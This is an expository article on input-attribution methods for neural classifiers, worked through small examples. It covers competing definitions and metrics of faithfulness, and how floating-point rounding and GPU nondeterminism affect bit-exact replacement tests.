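# Faithfulness and bit-exact replacement tests for input-attribution methods on neural classifiers

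## How input attribution works

Input attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a trained machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts may be pixels, square patches of an image, or tokens (the words and word fragments into which a language model cuts text). The full set of scores is an attribution map, which for images people usually draw as a heatmap over the picture.

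An attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model computed, whether or not the heatmap looks sensible to a person. Researchers can't judge this by looking at the heatmap, so they test it. One way is to replace one thing, such as the class being explained or a layer of the network, and check whether the effect on the output or the scores matches what theory predicts. If theory predicts no change, they can check that the results before and after the replacement are identical bit for bit. To design such a test, they need to know what the method reads from the model and whether it draws random numbers.

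### The classifier and the target class

A neural classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes using layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, often adds a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0)$. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the standard design for images. Convolutional layers slide small learned filters across the picture and produce feature maps, one grid of activations per filter. Some of these layers also apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. A few fully connected layers follow, and then the output.

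The last layer gives one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

An attribution always explains the score of one class, called the target class. The target class need not be the one the network predicted, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. For example, one can ask which pixels count towards "cat" in a picture that the network labels "dog".

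The smallest useful example has two inputs, two classes and no hidden layers:

$$z_1 = 3x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + 2x_2$$

At $x=(2,1)$ the logits are 5 and 4, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the classifier picks class 1. In a linear model like this, input $i$ contributes its weight times its value, $w_{ic}x_i$, to the logit of class $c$. The contributions are $(6,-1)$ for class 1, which sum to 5, and $(2,2)$ for class 2, which sum to 4. The second input lowers the logit of class 1 and raises that of class 2, so a correct attribution has to change when the target class does. Most attribution methods are designed to extend this calculation to networks where no fixed weight connects an input to an output.

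Before applying any attribution method, one must choose whether to explain the logit or the softmax probability. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, define the gradient methods for both. The choice changes the result. In the example, the gradient of $z_1$ is $(3,-1)$, while the gradient of $p_1$ is about $(0.39,-0.59)$. The second input outweighs the first in the gradient of $p_1$ because raising it lowers $z_1$ and also raises the rival logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, faced the same choice when they generated images to maximise a class score. They used the logit because an optimiser can also raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes. From here on, $f_c(x)$ denotes the target logit.

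### Gradients

The gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues starts from the linear case. Near a given input, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the partial derivatives of the logit, so those derivatives can serve as scores:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. The original version of the method takes absolute values and, for a colour image, keeps the largest of the three channels at each pixel. In the example, the gradient for class 1 is $(3,-1)$, which becomes $(3,1)$ after taking absolute values. These numbers measure sensitivity. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) explain in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that a gradient shows what makes an image "more/less a car", but not what makes it a car.

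SmoothGrad, a common variant, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients to smooth out abrupt changes in the gradient between nearby inputs. It has no effect on a linear model, since the gradient is the same everywhere.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its input:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This reproduces $(6,-1)$ and $(2,2)$. The scores sum exactly to the logit in any linear model without a bias, and Montavon and colleagues show that the same holds for ReLU networks without biases. In those networks, multiplying the input by any $t\ge 0$ multiplies the output by $t$, so the network is linear along the ray from zero to the input. In general the sum only approximates $f_c(x)-f_c(0)$. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, derive the method as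 a first-order Taylor expansion without the remainder.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

A gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-input network, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

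Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole way. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input made of baseline values, which stand for the absence of each part (black for every pixel, say). It then averages the gradient over the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the flat network with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

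That score equals the rise in the output, and it always will. Completeness is the property that the scores sum to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f_c(x)-f_c(x')$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path. By the chain rule, the terms inside the integrals add up to $g'(\alpha)$, and integrating $g'$ from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)$. Completeness also gives the scores a unit, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out for both their size and their sign. In the linear example, a score of 6 means a gain of six logit units, and a score of $-1$ means a loss of one.

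The attributions depend on the baseline. In the linear example, a baseline of $(0,0)$ again gives $(6,-1)$ for class 1. A baseline of $(1,1)$ gives $(3,0)$, because the second input equals its baseline value and the logit rises only from 2 to 5.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ steps, so completeness, which is exact for the integral, holds only approximately for the computed result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking completeness and adding steps if the sum is off. For the flat network, with the slope at the kink set to 0, their formula gives 0.9 with 20 steps and about 0.993 with 300.

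### Changing the backward pass

The next group also works backwards from the target logit, but no longer with true derivatives.

Deconvolution, from Zeiler and Fergus, runs the network in reverse. It puts values back through each max-pooling layer to the positions where the maxima were, rectifies them, and applies the filters in flipped form. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this amounts to computing a gradient, except at the ReLUs. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, differs from the gradient in the same place. Let $a$ be the number that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ the signal arriving from above on the way back:

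- the gradient passes $R$ on where $a>0$;
- deconvolution passes $R$ on where $R>0$;
- guided backpropagation passes $R$ on where both are positive.

For three ReLUs with forward inputs $(2,-1,3)$ and backward signals $(-4,5,6)$, the gradient passes on $(-4,0,6)$, deconvolution passes on $(0,5,6)$, and guided backpropagation passes on $(0,0,6)$. The two-class example has no ReLUs, so all three methods return $(3,-1)$ if they start with the value 1 at the target logit.

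Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends back a quantity of its own, called relevance. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output to the score itself and require every layer to hold the same total. Each neuron $k$ hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one put in:

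$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_i$ is an activation and $w_{ik}$ a weight. For class 1 of the example, LRP divides a relevance of 5 in proportion to the contributions 6 and $-1$, which gives $\tfrac65\times5=6$ and $-\tfrac15\times5=-1$. LRP therefore satisfies a form of completeness in which the scores sum to the logit itself, with no baseline subtracted. Koenen and Wright also include the bias in the denominator, so the bias receives some of the relevance. They note that with this rule, LRP and gradient times input give the same scores in networks whose only non-linearities are ReLUs.

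Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single formula, so "LRP" covers many rules. Software usually applies them by overriding the backward step of each layer. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which keeps the division stable but loses some relevance. With an exaggerated ε of 1, the example gives about $(5,-0.83)$, a total of 4.17 instead of 5. Another rule counts only positive contributions, so it assigns all 5 units to the first input.

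### Feature maps and attention weights

Grad-CAM stops well short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work at the last convolutional layer, on the grounds that its feature maps still record where things are and already respond to parts of objects. For each feature map $A^k$ the method averages the gradient of the target logit over all $Z$ positions to get a single weight, then adds up the weighted maps and drops whatever is negative:

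$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the VGG image network, and software enlarges it to cover the picture. In the linear example, the two inputs can be treated as two positions in a single feature map. The gradients 3 and $-1$ average to 1, so the class 1 map is $(2,1)$. Each feature map gets only one weight, so the averaging removes the minus sign of the second input's gradient. The scores also need not sum to the logit.

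Attention rollout is for transformers, networks that treat an image or a text as a sequence of tokens. In each attention layer every token draws information from all the others, and a matrix of attention weights records how much it takes from each. In the classifiers at issue, one extra token gathers what the network needs for its decision, and the output layer reads only that token. Rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, follows these weights down to the input. In the version that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) sets out, it averages the attention matrix over the parallel "heads" of a layer and mixes it half and half with the identity matrix $I$, to allow for the residual connections that carry each token past the layer unchanged:

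$$\hat A = 0.5\,\bar A + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout then multiplies the mixed matrices of all the layers together and takes the row for the classification token. Suppose a network has one layer and two image patches, and the classification token gives weight 0.2 to itself and 0.5 and 0.3 to the patches. After mixing, the patches score 0.25 and 0.15. The calculation uses no logits, so, as Chefer and colleagues observe, rollout gives the same result for a given input for every target class.

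### Methods that only query the output

The remaining methods treat the network as a sealed box. They change the input, run the network again and compare outputs.

Occlusion is the simplest. It replaces one part $p$ of the input with a baseline value and records the drop:

$$\phi_p = f_c(x)-f_c(x \text{ without } p)$$

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and tracked the probability of the correct class. For one picture of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. In the linear example, setting the first input to 0 lowers the class 1 logit from 5 to $-1$, a drop of 6. Setting only the second input to 0 raises the logit from 5 to 6, which counts as a drop of $-1$.

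RISE, LIME and SHAP remove many parts at once. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write all three in terms of masks, lists of zeros and ones that say which parts stay. RISE draws $N$ masks at random, keeping each part with probability $p$, and weights each mask by the output it produces:

$$\phi_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(\text{input under mask } n)\,\frac{m_i^{(n)}}{p}$$

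where $m_i^{(n)}$ is 1 if mask $n$ keeps part $i$ and 0 otherwise. In expectation the score is the mean output over the masks that keep part $i$. With $p=\tfrac12$ and zero as the baseline value, the four possible masks of the linear example give class 1 logits of 0, 6, $-1$ and 5, and the expected scores are 5.5 and 2. The second input comes out positive although it lowers the logit, because RISE reports an average level of output and not a change in it.

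LIME also draws random masks, but then fits a simple model, usually a sparse linear one, to the outputs. The fit gives more weight to masks that stay close to the original input and uses a penalty to keep the model simple. The model's coefficients are the scores. Without the penalty, the fit recovers 6 and $-1$ exactly.

SHAP takes its scores from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $d$ parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present:

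$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of part $i$ is the average change in the output when part $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts one at a time. These scores satisfy completeness. Computing them exactly for $d$ parts requires $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts. KernelSHAP, the usual version for arbitrary models, therefore samples masks and fits a linear model as LIME does, with weights that would give the exact Shapley values if it ran every mask.

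Occlusion, integrated gradients and SHAP agree on the linear example, but they can differ on nonlinear models. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives $(1,0)$, because the smaller input determines the output along the whole path. The Shapley value gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Both attributions sum to the output, 1. Occlusion gives $(1,1)$, because removing either input reduces the output to zero. These values sum to 2, so occlusion violates completeness.

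The table lists what each method reads and whether it samples at random. The last column shows the class 1 scores from the linear example, using a baseline value of zero for methods that need one.

| Method | What it reads from the model | Random sampling | Class 1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | gradient of the target logit | no | (3, −1) |
| SmoothGrad | the same gradient, at noisy copies of the input | yes | (3, −1) |
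| Gradient times input | gradient of the target logit | no | (6, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | gradient of the target logit, at points along a path | no | (6, −1) |
| Deconvolution | weights, max-pooling positions, a signal sent back from the target logit | no | (3, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | the same, plus the sign of each ReLU's forward input | no | (3, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule | target logit, activations, weights | no | (6, −1) |
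| Grad-CAM | activations of one layer, gradient of the target logit at that layer | no | (2, 1), as one feature map |
| Attention rollout | attention weights | no | no attention to read |
| Occlusion | target output only | no | (6, −1) |
| RISE | target output only | yes | (5.5, 2) in expectation |
| LIME | target output only | yes | (6, −1) without the penalty |
| KernelSHAP | target output only | yes, unless it runs every mask | (6, −1) |

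## What it means for an attribution to be faithful

The methods in the table above give different scores even for a linear model with two inputs, and the differences are larger on real models. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Deciding which of two attributions is right requires a standard of correctness, which most researchers call faithfulness. However, they define it in conflicting ways, and it is easy to confuse with other things people want from an explanation.

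### Convincing, stable and useful maps can all be unfaithful

Some horse photographs in Pascal VOC, a standard image collection, carry a copyright watermark. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a classifier that relied on this watermark to recognise horses. The classifier no longer labelled a horse picture "horse" after the researchers removed the watermark, but it did give that label to a picture of a sports car on a meadow after they added the watermark. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) deliberately produced the same fault in a classifier for horses and zebras. That classifier reached perfect accuracy on a watermarked test set and 50% on a clean one, where it labelled every picture a horse.

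*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sharply distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. If an attribution method highlighted the horse's head and legs for the Pascal VOC classifier, most people would find the map convincing, but it would be wrong. The map that the 2019 researchers obtained highlighted the watermark. It looks odd as an explanation of "horse", but it matches what happened when they removed the watermark.

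An attribution map that highlights a watermark doesn't show that the classifier learned to rely on it. *Feature salience* (2026) trained cat-and-dog classifiers on data where a watermark went with one class, data where it carried no information about the class, and data with no watermark. It then added watermarks to the test images. All five attribution methods it tried highlighted the watermark for all of these classifiers, and the maps were similar to the output of a Laplace filter, which only detects edges. The maps could still be faithful, because even an unfamiliar mark might change the logit.

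*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied seven attribution methods to a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. On malignant scans, most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion, but their results differed substantially when the researchers removed the highlighted regions and measured the model's confidence. A radiologist couldn't have told from the heatmaps which methods would do better on this test. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation.

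They also show that an unfaithful explanation can be useful. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and distrust the others, so they make better decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answer.

Stability, meaning that similar inputs receive similar maps, is also a poor substitute for faithfulness. A method that always highlights the centre of the picture is perfectly stable but ignores the model. Conversely, a map can be unstable because it reflects the model. The gradient map of the earlier network $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ jumps at $x=1$ only because the function's slope changes abruptly there.

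### Four definitions and the wrong maps that satisfy them

Jacovi and Goldberg give the best-known definition, an informal one, in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This leaves open what a reasoning process is and how to compare two of them, so on its own it excludes very little. Someone could defend the horse-highlighting map by correctly pointing out that the classifier processes the horse's pixels. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers fill the gap with assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Another is that the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. Researchers need this second assumption before they can treat any heatmap as faithful, but it fails for a function as simple as $\min(x_1,x_2)$.

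Defining faithfulness by perturbation response avoids the word "reasoning". If a part matters, changing it should change the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out eight published versions. Two of them use only the set $R$ of highest-scoring parts:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f_c(x)-f_c(x\text{ without }R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f_c(x)-f_c(R\text{ alone})$$

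A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important parts hurts, and a low sufficiency score, because those parts alone nearly preserve the output. (The original versions use the probability of the predicted class.) A third version, infidelity, uses the scores themselves. It draws random perturbations $I$, subtracts them from the input, and averages the squared error of the change that the scores predict:

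$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I-[f_c(x)-f_c(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't detect wrong values if the right parts still rank highest. In the linear example from the previous section, with one part in $R$, the map $(1000, 999)$ scores the same as the correct $(6,-1)$. All three measures also depend on how the perturbation affects the network. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an output may drop merely because the training data contained no images damaged in this way. A map can then score well by highlighting the parts whose removal does the most damage.

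Completeness, the summing rule that integrated gradients satisfies, is also sometimes used as a criterion for faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues describe it only as a sanity check that the accounting is comprehensive. They are right not to claim more, because in the linear example $(6,-1)$, $(-1,6)$ and $(2.5,2.5)$ all sum to 5. A method that assigned the whole difference in output to the top-left pixel of every image would also satisfy completeness.

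Adding more requirements removes such maps, at a price. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, combine completeness with two others: an input that never affects the output scores zero, and the attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. For smooth models, the scores must then equal

$$\nabla f(x_0)\odot(x-x')+\text{a remainder}$$

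where $x_0$ is any chosen point and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the attribution method is also continuous in a suitable sense, the curvature of the model limits the size of the remainder. For a linear model it vanishes, which leaves gradient times input when the baseline is zero. Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that the requirements are too restrictive, because they may pass on the known faults of gradient times input, such as behaving like an edge detector, to every method that meets them.

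The most explicit definition comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to be interpretable from the start. They define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ and a tolerance $\xi$, and they ask for two things. Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance:

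$$|\Delta-\hat\Delta|\le\xi$$

where $\Delta$ is the change one observes on running the altered input and $\hat\Delta$ is the change predicted from the scores alone. Validity means that training prepared the model for the altered inputs, for example by masking tokens at random.

The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ shows how much depends on the family. Setting either input to zero, or both, lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true drop is 1 in all three cases. If the predicted drop for a set of inputs is the sum of their scores, the errors are:

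| Map | Remove $x_1$ | Remove $x_2$ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, $(1,1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, $(1,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Occlusion is exactly faithful for single removals, while integrated gradients is exactly faithful only for the removal of both inputs together. No pair of scores is exact for all three removals. The best pair is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, which has an error of one third on each. Even with complete knowledge of the function, we therefore can't say whether a map is faithful here without specifying the interventions.

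The definition also shows why completeness is so weak. Completeness requires exact agreement for a family with only one member, the replacement of the whole input by the baseline. AKcareless choice of family or a loose tolerance lets through maps that are just as bad. Validity has a different drawback, which is that it concerns the model's training more than the map. Madsen and colleagues hold that occlusion and SHAP, with their usual baseline values, fail it on ordinary models. By that rule, occlusion scores for an ordinary photo classifier are unfaithful even if they exactly predict the effect of covering any part of the photo with a grey square. The rule suits Guide Labs, whose own model trains on masked text, but Sundararajan and colleagues raised the worry behind it nine years earlier.

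### The function or the computation

Most of these definitions look only at inputs and outputs. Many researchers think that this misses the point, and that an explanation should match what happened inside the network. Two small networks bring out the difference. Both take two inputs that are never negative, like pixel brightnesses:

$$A(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad B(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

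Networks $A$ and $B$ both always output $x_1$. At the input $(2,3)$, $A$'s hidden neuron has activation 2, while $B$'s two hidden neurons have activations 5 and 3, and $B$'s output layer subtracts the second from the first.

An attribution that is faithful to the function must give $A$ and $B$ the same map. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives $(2,0)$ for both. The LRP rule that counts only positive contributions gives $(2,0)$ for $A$ but $(0.8,1.2)$ for $B$, because it passes all the relevance to the hidden neuron with activation 5 and then divides it between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 3. Judged by the function, the 1.2 is an error, since changing $x_2$ never affects the output.

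*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) stated the functional view early, and Sundararajan and colleagues turned it into a requirement called implementation invariance. They argue that attributing an output means assigning credit or blame for it to the inputs, a definition that doesn't refer to how the function is implemented. They add that training can reach different weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting point, and that this difference shouldn't affect the explanation.

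By contrast, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that, over some distribution of data, its intermediate values for each layer closely match the model's activations. "Copy the first input" is behaviourally faithful to both networks but explanatorily faithful only to $A$, because $B$ has activations of 5 and 3 where the explanation gives 2.

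The 5 and the 3 matter partly because $B$'s output is independent of $x_2$ only because two neurons cancel. If an engineer prunes the second neuron to save memory, the output at $(2,3)$ goes from 2 to 5 and now depends on $x_2$. The engineer could not have predicted this from the map $(2,0)$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a broader reason: they want to know how a network generalises to new data, and they think its internal structure explains this.

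A defender of the functional view can reply that the pruned network computes a different function and so gets a different map. They can add that an attribution map has only one number per input part, so it cannot record a cancellation. The LRP map $(0.8,1.2)$ shows that $x_2$ enters the computation of $B$ but omits the subtraction that makes $x_2$ irrelevant, so it describes the internals badly too.

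The computational view has a better argument in practice, because nobody can check two large networks on every input. A classifier that relies on the watermark and one that recognises horses may agree on every watermarked test photograph. They compute different functions, so the functional view also allows them different maps, but a tester who sees only their outputs on those photographs can't tell them apart, whereas examining their internal computations might reveal the difference.

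Shanklin and colleagues observe that a better measuring procedure would not settle a dispute of this kind, because the dispute is about which facts count as evidence of accuracy. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) applies behavioural faithfulness to the question of why a model made a particular decision, and explanatory faithfulness to the question of how it solves a whole class of problems. Madsen and colleagues draw on both standards. They require agreement and validity for a model to count as inherently interpretable, and also require that the attributed variables take part in the computation that produces the output.

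The functional standard has the stronger case for attribution maps, because a map can explain only a particular decision. But the standard doesn't determine a single correct map. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both depend only on the function, but they give different attributions for $\min(x_1,x_2)$.

### Metrics that rank the same maps differently

Metrics built on different definitions of faithfulness sometimes rank the same attribution maps in different orders. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) tested six metrics on text classifiers. For one sentence from a film review, sufficiency ranked word omission (occlusion applied to words) first of four methods and LIME last. A metric that counts how many top-scoring words one must delete before the predicted class changes ranked LIME first and word omission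 last.

Chan and colleagues then tested which metrics to trust. They assumed that a map from any real method is very likely more faithful than random scores, and measured how often each metric ranked the real map higher. They needed this assumption because they had no independent way to tell which maps are correct. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, comprehensiveness ranked the real map higher in 76.7% of pairs and sufficiency in 73.6%. The worst metric, which checks only whether deleting the single top word changes the predicted class, did so in 8.1%. Its result is far below chance because it returns only yes or no, so many pairs tie, and ties count as failures. Even the best metric failed to rank the real map higher in almost a quarter of pairs, and the test can't show whether a metric ranks two real methods correctly.

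Later work on images found the same sensitivity to how parts of the input are removed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that rankings from deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore parts in order of their scores, depend heavily on the baseline value used to fill the removed parts. In the breast MRI experiments of Poolpol and colleagues, filling deleted patches with black gave Grad-CAM a score of 0.347 and a random ordering 0.355, where lower is better. When the researchers instead blocked the patches inside the transformer's attention layers, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ordering 0.512. Black fill had therefore nearly hidden Grad-CAM's advantage over a random ordering. The order of the two best methods also changed with the fill, but the evidence for this is weaker because the margins were well inside the confidence intervals. The classifier was only 57% accurate,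 so these results may not hold for more accurate models.

One might hope that the metrics are noisy instruments for a single quantity and that better measurement would bring them together. Shanklin and colleagues show by example that this can't be the whole story. Their model has four on/off inputs, all on, and an output of 20. Switching off one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three maps, using the top two inputs for sufficiency and comprehensiveness and single removals for infidelity:

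| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(12,3,2,1)$ | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| $(2,4,3,1)$ | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| $(2,1,4,3)$ | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different map best, even though the example involves no noise or sampling. The map $(12,3,2,1)$ exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but its top two inputs on their own produce an output of only 1, because the inputs interact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, which one can apply only after deciding what the map is supposed to describe.

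US lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. The notice is accurate as a division of responsibility, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should fix or check for errors.

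The size and sign of a score may need to be judged separately. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a model and compared the scores with measured causal effects. Scores computed for each input predicted the direction of an effect better than scores computed over the whole dataset. Their advantage in predicting its importance disappeared once the researchers controlled for how active the features were, and in one part of the experiment the whole-dataset scores did better. Most of the associations between scores and effects were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

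### Testing without a known correct map

These evaluations have no ground-truth attributions to check against. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that metrics therefore usually show only roughly how a method compares with its competitors. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier been unable to think of an empirical evaluation that separated errors caused by unnatural inputs, flaws in the model and flaws in the attribution method. For example, if a map highlights the grass beside a horse, the method may be wrong, or the classifier may be using the grass.

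A tester who doesn't know the correct map can still make a change whose consequences are known in advance. On the functional view, replacing network $A$ with $B$ must leave the map unchanged. Switching the target class in the linear example must change the map, as the previous section showed. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) goes further by changing the training data. It adds a watermark and reassigns labels to weaken the original signals, so that a model can perform well only by using the watermark.

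Such tests are better at identifying unfaithful methods than at confirming faithful ones. Because its map never changes, a method that always highlights the centre of the image passes when $A$ replaces $B$ but fails when the tester switches the target class.

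## What bit-exact equality is and when a replacement test can demand it

Two attribution maps are bit-exactly equal if they match in every stored bit. This is the strictest way to check that a map has stayed the same, and it needs no threshold for how small a difference to ignore. But computers round their results, so two calculations that are equal on paper often differ in the last digits. A test that requires bit-exact equality between such calculations can reject a correct method.

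### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the documentation of a widely used neural-network library, puts the limit at about 7 decimal digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. The processor rounds any result that needs more, so the grouping of a sum can change the answer. In double precision,

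$$(0.1+0.2)+0.3=0.6000000000000001,\qquad 0.1+(0.2+0.3)=0.6$$

The numbers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form. The stored 0.2 is slightly too large and the stored 0.3 is too small by the same amount, so adding those two first gives exactly 0.5. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first gives 0.30000000000000004, and the error remains in the final total. The two totals are adjacent double-precision numbers, but their bits differ. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change the result.

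The effect is larger when the numbers differ greatly in size. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme case in which $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. The article also adds eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, although the true total is zero.

Rounding can make outputs differ even between the small networks $A$ and $B$ from the previous section, which both compute $x_1$ in exact arithmetic. At the input $(0.1,0.2)$, $A$ returns 0.1, while $B$ computes $(0.1+0.2)-0.2$ and returns 0.10000000000000003. At $(2,3)$ both return exactly 2, because small whole numbers need no rounding.

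### What changes the order on real hardware

Large networks usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which split a long sum among many parallel cores and then combine the partial totals. One way to combine them is atomic addition, where each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions can change from run to run. Parallel sums on ordinary processors have a similar problem. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, repeated one parallel sum ten times on such a processor and got five different totals, which differed from the sixteenth digit on. When they fixed the order of the additions, all ten totals were identical.

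GPUs can give repeatable results. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time, and it notes that the forward pass of a language model typically contains no atomic additions. The backward pass is less reliable, which matters for every method that uses gradients. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), three of the library's four attention routines are deterministic in the forward pass but, by default, not in the backward pass. A transformer can therefore return identical logits on every run while its gradient map changes. Image networks have the same weakness. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists adaptive average pooling, reflection padding and bilinear interpolation among the operations with no deterministic backward pass on a GPU. A tester therefore has to check that the map repeats, not just the logits.

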